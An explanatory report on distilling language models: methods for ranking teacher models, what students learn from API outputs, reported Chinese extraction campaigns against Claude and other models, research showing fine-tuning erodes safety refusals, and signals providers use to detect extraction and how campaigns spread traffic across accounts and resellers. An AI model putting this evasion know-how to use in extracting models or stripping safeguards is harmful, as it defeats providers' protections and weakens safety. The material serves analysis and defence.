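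Yang and colleagues then used the ratio to choose among six candidate teachers, leaving out those that had worked well for every student. They scored 200 solutions from each candidate. Qwen-3-30B-Thinking ranked first by the ratio for all five students. It was the best choice for three of them, and the other two scored 1.4 and 1.8 points lower than with their best teacher. Magistral-Small ranked first by GRACE, a rival score, for four of the students, and choosing by GRACE gave worse results than choosing by the ratio for every student.

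But Qwen-3-30B-Thinking also had the highest test score of the six, so a developer who picked the strongest model would have made the same choice. The full set of 11 teachers is a better test. There the ratio is lowest for QwQ-32B with every student, and students trained with that teacher score on average 0.6 points lower than with the best teacher for each student. With the strongest model as the teacher, they score about 2.0 points lower. Choosing by the ratio instead of by strength therefore raised scores by about 1.4 points, and it did so by identifying one good teacher for all the students.

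A developer can also use the ratio to choose a teacher for each problem. Yang and colleagues collected 33 solutions to each problem, three from each of 11 teachers, and kept the one with the lowest ratio. Four of the five students did better with this mixture than with their best single teacher, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The gain is small for 33 times as much generation, but the method takes little extra work for a developer who already has solutions from several teachers.

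### GRACE: scoring the student's gradients

Panigrahi and colleagues look at how a teacher's text would change the student. For each solution, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. If different solutions would push the parameters by large amounts in conflicting directions, the student may have trouble learning anything general from them. GRACE (Gradient Cross-validation Evaluation) turns this idea into a score in five steps.

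1. The teacher writes four solutions to each of 512 problems. This sample is about 60 times smaller than the training set.

2. The untrained student computes its gradient for each solution, averaged over the tokens. A random projection compresses the billion or more numbers in each gradient to 512. Because average gradients shrink as solutions get longer, the software multiplies each one by the logarithm of the solution's length.

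3. G-Norm measures the size of the gradients, as the average of their squared lengths. A low value suggests that the solutions are close to what the student can already do.

4. G-Vendi measures their spread. It ignores size and finds what share λ of the gradients lies along each direction, then takes the entropy of the shares, −sum of λ × ln λ. A high value means that the solutions are diverse.

5. GRACE combines size and spread by cross-validation. It divides the problems into ten parts and holds out one. From the other nine it calculates the share λ for each direction, and from the held-out part the average squared size s of the gradients along that direction. The score for the part is the sum over directions of s / (λ + a small constant), and the final score is the average over all ten parts. Lower is better.

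Suppose there were only two directions and the constant were negligible:

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares λ in the other nine parts | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Squared sizes s in the held-out part | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| G-Norm of the held-out part | 4 | 4 |
| G-Vendi of the other nine parts | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| GRACE | 8 | 22.2 |

The gradients are equally large, but half of Teacher B's held-out gradient lies in a direction that the other solutions rarely cover. Dividing by 0.1 makes that half contribute 20 of the 22.2. The student would learn in that direction from only a few solutions, so what it learns is less likely to carry over to new problems.

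Diversity alone would be a poor guide to choosing a teacher. When Panigrahi and colleagues let the 1B student act as its own teacher, its answers had a G-Vendi score of 5.93, the highest of any teacher, but the student trained on them solved only 4% of the problems. Near-random answers count as diverse because they push the parameters in many directions. They also produce large gradients, and in this case their G-Norm was the highest of all, so a score that includes gradient size can be used to reject them.

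On GSM8K, G-Norm, which measures only gradient size, mostly separated one model family from another and couldn't rank the good teachers. As a teacher's sampling temperature rose, G-Norm and G-Vendi both increased steadily, but the students' results rose and then fell. GRACE came close to the best temperature for two Qwen teachers, suggesting 0.9 and 0.5 when the best values were 0.8 and 0.4.

### What GRACE predicted

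The main experiments used 15 teachers of 1.5B to 70B parameters, each at eight temperatures. The students trained on 16 responses to every problem, including wrong ones. The table shows each score's correlation with the student's accuracy, then how many percentage points of accuracy the student lost by using the choice the score ranked highest instead of the best one available.

| Student and problems | GRACE | G-Norm | G-Vendi |
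|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 0.86 / 0.3 | 0.55 / 4.9 | 0.44 / 14.5 |
| OLMo 1B, GSM8K | 0.74 / 0.1 | 0.41 / 9.1 | 0.48 / 8.2 |
| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 0.89 / 0.1 | 0.69 / 5.0 | 0.53 / 13.4 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 0.88 / 3.9 | 0.90 / 3.9 | 0.74 / 12.4 |

Panigrahi and colleagues report two figures for G-Norm's loss for the first student, 4.9 and 10.8 points, and GRACE did much better by either figure. With the teacher GRACE selected, that student scored 51.9%, 7.4 points higher than with the strongest teacher. On MATH, GRACE's advantage over the strongest teacher was 2.0 points, and the simpler G-Norm did just as well.

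It is unclear why GRACE works. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that a low GRACE score limits how much the student's parameters depend on any single problem, which usually helps a model to generalise. But the proof covers only one step of training and concerns loss, not accuracy. In their experiments, GRACE predicted the student's accuracy well but was almost unrelated to its loss after training.

GRACE did less well in Yang and colleagues' test of 11 teachers, with an average correlation of 0.59. The kind of text may explain the difference. Panigrahi and colleagues' teachers wrote a few hundred tokens per solution, while most of Yang and colleagues' wrote around 10,000. Long reasoning traces contain a lot of restating and rechecking, and Panigrahi and colleagues warn that repetition can make GRACE deceptively low, because a student easily predicts repeated text and its gradient there is small.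 No one has tested this explanation directly. Panigrahi and colleagues also didn't compare GRACE with the rank-surprisal ratio, so the ratio may have no advantage on short solutions.

The ratio also takes less compute. Scoring 5,000 long traces with an 8B student took one GPU-hour, compared with six for G-Norm, which needs the same gradients as GRACE. *LESSER* (2026) reduces this difference by using gradients from only the student's output layer, which it extracted 3.9 to 5.4 times faster than full GRACE extracts its gradients. Its rankings correlated with those of full GRACE at 0.94 to 0.98 and put the same teacher first.

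### Outside mathematics

The best evidence for both scores comes from mathematics, with students of at most 14B parameters for the ratio and 3B for GRACE. Panigrahi and colleagues ran one test on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the teacher's own score predicted the students' results better than GRACE did (correlation of 0.82 against 0.56). Still, the teacher with the best GRACE score produced a slightly better student than the strongest teacher did, at 59.5% against 58.6%. The best possible result was 61%.

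In medicine, choosing the strongest teacher worked. *MedPsy* (2026) compared 4B students trained on the same 170,000 prompts, with answers from the highest-scoring candidate, from another medical model, or from both. Choosing the strongest teacher raised the score by 11 points on HealthBench, which grades open-ended medical answers, but the students scored within half a point of one another on multiple-choice questions. For text search, *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (2026) reports that the lowest-scoring teacher produced the best student, though its distillation method didn't involve generated text.

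The ratio has been tested outside mathematics only once, and indirectly. Yang and colleagues trained student models on mathematics solutions chosen by the ratio, and these models averaged 40.4% on hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, compared with 35.3% for models trained on randomly chosen solutions. The benefit therefore isn't confined to mathematics questions, but this result doesn't show that the ratio can rank teachers of programming or medicine.

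A high correlation also depends on which teachers a study included. Obviously bad teachers raise it, but a developer has usually excluded those already. The remaining candidates differ only slightly, and forecasts are least reliable when the differences are small.

### A procedure for ranking teachers

1. Draw up a shortlist as in the procedure for text-only teachers, and note each candidate's own score on the target tasks. Have every candidate write one full solution to the same 200 problems, at the settings you would use for the real data.

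2. Read about ten solutions from each. Remove candidates that repeat themselves, leave out the reasoning or answer in the wrong format, because neither score reliably detects these faults.

3. Let the student read each solution after its problem, in the format planned for training. Record the probability and rank of every token in the solution, but not of those in the problem, and count ranks above 100 as 100.

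4. Calculate the average rank and average surprisal for each solution. For each teacher, add up the 200 average ranks and divide by the sum of the 200 average surprisals. Averaging within each solution first prevents a few very long ones from dominating.

5. Treat small differences as ties. For Yang and colleagues' teachers with long solutions, the ratio from 200 solutions differed from the one for all 5,000 by up to 0.05. Repeat the calculation with limits of 50 and 500 on the ranks, and be wary if the order changes.

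6. If the solutions are short and the student has 3B parameters or fewer, calculate GRACE as well, which needs 512 problems with four solutions each. If the two scores disagree, keep the favourite of each.

7. Run short training trials with the two best-ranked teachers and with the candidate that has the highest score of its own. Outside mathematics, use the ranking only to drop the candidates at the bottom, and let the trials decide among the rest.

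## What a student gains from the outputs of an API

The developers in most of these experiments could read all the text their teachers generated. Customers of a commercial API usually get less of a model's text, and many providers forbid them to train competing models on what they get. How strictly a provider should protect its outputs depends on how much capability a student can gain from them.

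### Five kinds of output

| Output | Use in training | What the student can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Supervised fine-tuning | Facts, format and style |
| Reasoning traces | Supervised fine-tuning on trace and answer | How to work through a problem |
| Grades | Reward in reinforcement learning | Which of its own attempts to repeat |
| Transcripts of tool use and coding | Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's actions | When to search, run or test something, and how to recover from errors |
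| Generated tasks | Practice problems for reinforcement learning | Whatever the student works out by trial and error |

A student learns from answers, traces and transcripts by imitating their text. In a transcript, the teacher's actions alternate with the computer's replies, such as error messages. Developers usually train the student only on the actions, because it will never have to write the replies.

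When a student learns from grades, it writes its own solutions and the teacher scores them. Suppose the teacher grades four solutions to a problem 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. A common method subtracts the average, 0.5, which leaves rewards of 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. Training then makes the first solution more likely and the last one less likely, so the student benefits from the teacher's judgement without copying its text. A strong grader is most valuable when no simple program can check the work. *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an example. Anyone can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a whole codebase still has every feature after conversion to another programming language.

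A generated task might be a programming problem with tests to check the solution. The student attempts the problem repeatedly, and the test results determine its reward. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises.

Developers also use strong models to remove errors and duplicates from data they already have. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI describes most distillation as fairly benign processing of this kind, in which a model uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

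### Style without ability

Early research suggested that students gained little from final answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's responses. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and reasoning, training on more responses to a broad mix of requests closed little or none of the gap between the students and ChatGPT. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the raters mistook for competence.

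Narrow training worked much better than broad imitation. When the requests resembled the questions in one factual test, the student's accuracy on that test rose sharply. Starting with a better base model also helped far more than adding broad imitation data. Most of the ChatGPT responses in the training data showed little working, so the students trained on its conclusions without learning how to reach them.

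### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with six smaller student models fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. About three quarters of these were reasoning traces. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one of the students, for more than 10,000 steps. The table combines the results from DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, with those that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists by size. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions with four options each.

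| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The distilled 32B model scored almost 26 points higher on AIME than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This comparison excludes the cost of training R1, but an outsider who distills someone else's model doesn't pay that cost.

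Reinforcement learning on a model of this size can produce better results than it did in DeepSeek's experiment. Alibaba used it to train QwQ-32B, which has the same number of parameters, and in March 2025 reported a score of 79.5% on AIME. Alibaba started from a "cold-start" checkpoint, a model already fine-tuned on some examples, and didn't say where those examples came from, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

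The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but little of it on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. Size is one reason, and another is that DeepSeek made the 1.5B and 7B students from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, and the two larger ones from general versions.

The 2026 experiments show that a student may need little text. Training on only about 60 million tokens of R1 solutions brought Yang and colleagues' 14B student within 14 points of R1 in mathematics. Results were weaker for agents, since even the best of Raoof and colleagues' students completed only a third of its software repairs.

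Distillation doesn't always help this much. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same datasets. In mathematics, distillation improved a 0.5B student's results by 10.4% but a 7B student's by only 0.2%. The larger student had little to learn because its teachers, at 7B to 14B parameters, were only slightly better than it was, and the 256-token limit on text excluded long traces.

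### New ability or ability the student already had

A student may improve because training taught it something new or made it use existing knowledge more reliably. The number of training examples can help distinguish the two. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model whose API showed them at the time. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems (26.7% to 50%). A thousand examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must have been in the student already.

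A second test gives the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If distillation raises that rate to 50%, the student has become much more reliable at something it could already do. If the student still failed after hundreds of attempts before distillation but succeeds afterward, the ability is probably new.

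Yue, Chen and colleagues used this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both were given many attempts. The 7B model distilled from R1 stayed ahead of its base model at any number of attempts. Distillation therefore seems to make a student more reliable and also, at least in mathematics, to extend what it can solve.

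A student can give better answers without reasoning like its teacher. Ramesh and colleagues found that students' accuracy in mathematics was not significantly related to how often their answers matched their teachers', and that accurate students often didn't reproduce their teachers' steps.

### Narrow and general gains

Epoch AI estimates that distillation let R1's students match other models with several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude less on MATH. For a broad set of tasks, it guesses, with low confidence, that the saving is several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats this figure as an upper limit on what distillation saves.

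Some gains carry over to other subjects. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of well-chosen mathematics solutions extended to science questions. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that, in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when its training exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is or how much the student's base model could have helped without distillation.

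### Answers, summaries and full traces

A student learns more from answers with explanations than from answers alone. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained small models on answers and, as a second task, on a large model's short explanations of them. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, training with explanations on an eighth of the examples produced a better model than training on all of the examples with answers alone.

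The value of a long trace to the student lies mainly in how its steps fit together. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long traces, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, but deleting steps or shuffling their order lowered it much more. This fits the idea that the mathematics is already in the student model and the traces mostly teach it a way of working.

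Providers that hide the full reasoning often return a summary. A summary leaves out steps but is still coherent, so it may resemble the short solutions that Li, Yue and colleagues compared with long reasoning traces. Only the larger students in their study learned more from the long traces, so hiding traces may mainly protect a provider against developers who train large students. This is uncertain because the long and short solutions came from different teachers.

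None of these experiments used the summaries that providers actually return. To measure what hiding the reasoning achieves, a provider could train copies of the same student on the same problems, one with its model's answers alone, one with answers and summaries, and one with answers and full traces.

### How much of Chinese progress comes from extraction

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the strongest claim. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and publish no measurement of what the models gained. They also say that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5,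 released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and neither can have helped to train the original R1.

CNAS argues that competitive companies would not invest so much in extraction if it weren't worthwhile. That is plausible, but it implies only that the outputs are worth more than they cost, and API outputs are cheap compared with training a leading model. CNAS also compares the amount of data extracted with the amount used to fine-tune R1. Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that R1's fine-tuning data contained 6.4 billion. CNAS says that even a third of the extracted total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but it would be only about 8 to 21 times as large. Lambert estimated DeepSeek's share at less than 4 billion tokens.

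In Interconnects, Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, though he thought the much larger collections by MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve post-training. His view of DeepSeek is now out of date, since Anthropic attributed more than 12 million exchanges to the company over 14 days in July 2026. He also made two arguments that don't depend on volume. A developer can't simply add another model's outputs to its training data, because some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. And the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts.

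*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly describes distilled data as mostly "cold-start" material, which prepares a model for reinforcement learning. It attributes the major gains in ability to the reinforcement learning.

But a student's training before reinforcement learning can decide whether reinforcement learning works at all, as CNAS points out. Suppose a student makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns only from problems it solves at least once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, it solves about 1.6% of the problems. If fine-tuning on a teacher's traces raises that chance to 10%, it solves about 81%. The teacher's text could then make most of the later progress possible, even if it is a small part of the training data. Whether it does depends on how well the student would have done with other preparation.

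A student that goes on to its own reinforcement learning can overtake its teacher, so a high ranking neither proves nor rules out a large contribution from extraction. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive told The Information that this challenged the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by distillation. A White House memorandum from April had said that models distilled without authorisation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true and pointed to the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

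China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, while also calling distillation widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary. But according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that distillation from US models had spread from research into industry. These records mostly concern smaller systems that preserve selected skills, so they provide little evidence about the leading models.

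In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company from distilling other companies' models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that he acknowledged the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind. He also argued that distillation could narrow the gap with the leading models but would hardly allow a company to surpass them. A former ByteDance researcher says in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* that some labs distilled Claude "just to be fast", because they were short of chips and good data.

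The few numerical estimates fall between the extremes. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the gap of three to six months between Chinese and US models could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. If either is right, extraction matters a good deal, but most of the Chinese companies' ability comes from their own work. Both estimates are judgements, however, and even Wildeford and Bearman, who advocate sanctions, concede in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the size of the transfer is disputed.

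### Evidence that could settle the question

CNAS describes the ideal experiment as training a Chinese company's model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A US provider could run a smaller version with an open base model and its own API. It would train one student on text from its own model and a second on text from the best open model, give a third no teacher's text, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to all three. The difference between the first two matters most, because a company that lost access to Claude would probably turn to another teacher. The company might lose little in mathematics, since the 4B model in Yang and colleagues' experiments taught as well as R1. It might lose more on long programming tasks, where good teachers are scarcer.

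Two changes in 2026 are also rough natural experiments. One is ByteDance's ban. If its models fall further behind those of Chinese rivals with similar amounts of compute, extraction probably matters a great deal. The other is Anthropic's new countermeasures, which Hindustan Times reports cut the data collected from its models by 90–99%. If Chinese development depends mainly on extraction, the gap should widen over the next generation or two of models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, but its measurements range from 4 to 14, so a change of a month or two would prove nothing. New limits on chip exports could also widen the gap on their own.

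### Whether safeguards carry over

The Forum says that students distilled for programming learn little, if any, of their teacher's safety training. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled from it, and Wildeford and Bearman warn that a copy can lack them. None of the three gives measurements. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says more cautiously that research "suggests" distillation can erode safety.

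Published measurements show that whether a student picks up its teacher's caution depends on the training data. Gudibande and colleagues found that students trained on ChatGPT's ordinary responses wrote less toxic text than their base models did, so they picked up some of the teacher's caution along with its style. But those base models had no earlier safety training that the new training could have weakened.

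A student that already refuses harmful requests can become less safe when trained on a teacher's outputs. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with responses from an OpenAI model. The model then complied with 16.1% of harmful requests, up from 0.3%. Reasoning traces can have a similar effect. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that the 70B model DeepSeek distilled from R1 was less safe than the Llama model it was built on. R1's safeguards were weak, though, so this doesn't show how traces from a teacher with stronger safeguards would affect a student.

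A student can learn to refuse only if its training data includes refusals, and a collection of mathematics solutions or coding sessions contains hardly any. Some safeguards can't be copied because they are separate programs that screen requests and responses. A developer who wants a safe student can add refusals to the data, train the student further and test it before release. Without these steps, the student will probably gain more of the teacher's ability than of its safe behavior.

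## Signs of extraction in the campaigns that have been reported

Most public knowledge of extraction comes from companies describing their own traffic. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made accusations in February 2026. On February 12, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. On the same day, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the abilities of OpenAI's models and those of other leading companies, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models and obtain their outputs, Just Security reports.

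Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on February 23 with more detail. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and the model's response). In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of such attacks, including these three, and gave new figures for five of the seven.

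| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

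DeepSeek's figure rose about eightyfold. Some of that increase may come from better detection, since a provider can count only the traffic it detects.

Anthropic first accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators on June 10. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Unless Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5, an average of about 2.2 million a day for eight weeks. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but it would mean that the campaign grew a great deal after the letter.

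On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024. The agencies listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models targeted. The White House had made a similar accusation against Chinese entities in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

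OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a much smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began on July 1, and OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. OpenAI then found related prompts from over 15,000 users and stopped the campaign by July 28.

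None of these figures is a count of training examples. Moonshot, for instance, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed the answers off as those of its Kimi model. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. But the counts leave out conversations that companies bought from intermediaries, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Such a purchase creates no new traffic for the provider to detect.

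### What the requests contain

Anthropic published a prompt similar to those it had seen in the February campaigns. The prompt instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights backed by "complete and transparent reasoning". One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. A training set needs many examples of the same skill in the same format, so the person collecting it keeps the instructions and changes the problem, which individual users rarely do at this scale.

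A legitimate business may also send the same instructions many times. An insurer that summarises claims with Claude might send them 50,000 times a month, each time with a different claim. The attached material is a better clue to extraction than the repeated instructions. The insurer's claims come from its own customers and include many nearly identical cases, while someone building a training set has a reason to choose varied problems and avoid duplicates.

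The subject of the requests is another clue. MiniMax's traffic concentrated on programming and tool use, and Moonshot's on the same skills, plus data analysis and computer vision. A rival would pay a great deal to acquire these abilities. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the US agencies describe campaigns with thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use". But a company that sells a popular coding assistant also sends almost nothing except programming tasks, and could easily send millions of them.

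Requests for reasoning are a stronger sign of extraction, because a student model learns much more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Someone who wants a program repaired usually needs only the repaired program. Anthropic found requests for reasoning in the traffic of DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Alibaba's pipeline added the same prompt to every request. But a tutoring service would also ask for every step of every solution, as would a safety researcher who studies whether a model's explanations are honest.

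DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against a rubric, and Zhipu had it score training data, but an evaluator's traffic can look the same. For example, a hospital choosing between five chatbots might ask Claude to mark 2,000 answers from each against a list of medical criteria. The hospital's job ends after those 10,000 answers, while a company training a student model keeps sending new attempts at similar problems, and the attempts should gradually improve.

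Another sign is a request that contains a conversation from another chatbot. Xiaomi replayed conversations between its MiMo models and their users through Claude, most of them just as a free trial of one model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect these conversations. But a shop that wants to replace its chatbot might also replay old conversations through Claude to see whether the new answers are better.

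### How the accounts behave

The volume of requests from one account is a poor sign of extraction. The averages below are the published totals divided by the number of accounts and days. The row for Moonshot covers only the customer requests the company forwarded to Claude.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
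| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

At Alibaba's peak, the average account sent a request every 100 seconds, day and night. In the other four rows, the average account was no busier than an ordinary chatbot user. A programmer with a coding agent can send hundreds of requests in a day, because the agent sends one at every step. A request limit low enough to catch the campaign against OpenAI would stop nearly everyone, so a provider has to look for links between accounts.

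Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical, coordinated patterns. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further indicators from the agencies' advisory, such as use without idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit, but all of these signs have possible innocent explanations.

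| Signal | Why it suggests extraction | Innocent customer with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts share a payment method or have similar registration details | One organisation may be dividing its work to stay under the limits for each account | A university that pays for all its laboratories with one card |
| Accounts start, stop and change together | One program may be controlling them | Offices that use the same software to run a report every morning at nine |
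| A new account reaches its limit on the first day | The work was ready before the account existed, while most new customers begin with a few trials | A company moving a finished product from another provider |
| Requests arrive evenly for 24 hours a day | People take breaks and sleep | A customer-service chatbot with users in every time zone |
| A personal subscription carries as much traffic as a company | A fixed monthly price makes bulk collection cheap | A programmer who leaves several coding agents running overnight |

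Synchronised timing is strong evidence that accounts are connected when it is repeated. Suppose that 1,000 unrelated customers each start work at a random minute in an eight-hour day. They form 499,500 pairs, and on any one day about 1,040 pairs will start in the same minute by chance. Only about two pairs will do so on each of two days, and the chance that any pair does so on each of three days is less than 1 in 200. Accounts that start together every day for a week are almost certainly connected. The connection may still be innocent, since office software may be scheduled to run at nine o'clock every day.

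SecureWorld reports that the agencies accuse StepFun of spreading requests over a pool of its employees' accounts. Shared subscriptions have a similar weakness as a signal, because companies that aren't training a rival model share them too. A small company might share ten subscriptions among thirty people, for example, which may break the provider's terms.

Signals are more informative in combination than alone. Laboratories at one university may share a payment card, but they work at different times and on different subjects. If 300 accounts share a card, become active within the same minute and send variations of one programming prompt, there are few innocent explanations. One is that a company is testing coding tools, so even this combination justifies a closer look more than an automatic ban. Statistical detectors quantify such combinations.

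### Where the requests come from

A provider also sees each request's IP address, which can reveal that accounts with unrelated names use the same server. The request's metadata may include other details, such as a time zone, software version or device identifier. Customers don't usually think about this information, so it can reveal connections between accounts that their prompts don't.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so companies there reach it through intermediaries, known as transfer stations, that resell access to foreign models. Many accounts behind one intermediary suggest that someone is avoiding the regional restriction, but the customers may be ordinary programmers. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned local developers in June about the security risks of such services, which implies that developers use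 them for everyday work. Anthropic found that one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests, so a provider that counted all of the network's traffic as extraction would overstate the size of the campaign.

The agencies also treat sudden changes in an account's metadata as an indicator. One person normally uses a few devices in a few places, so an account that seems to change its computer and country every hour probably serves several people or programs. But a consultant who travels with privacy software can look much the same for a week. The agencies also mention frequent switching between models, but an evaluator comparing models normally does this too.

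Such checks can be unpopular even when they work. According to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*, Anthropic quietly introduced a check in March for Chinese time zones, proxies and web domains linked to Chinese AI companies. It withdrew the check after a researcher discovered it and critics accused the company of behaving like Big Brother. A time zone is also weak evidence, because a student who moves from Shanghai to Paris and never changes the clock on her laptop would still show a Chinese one.

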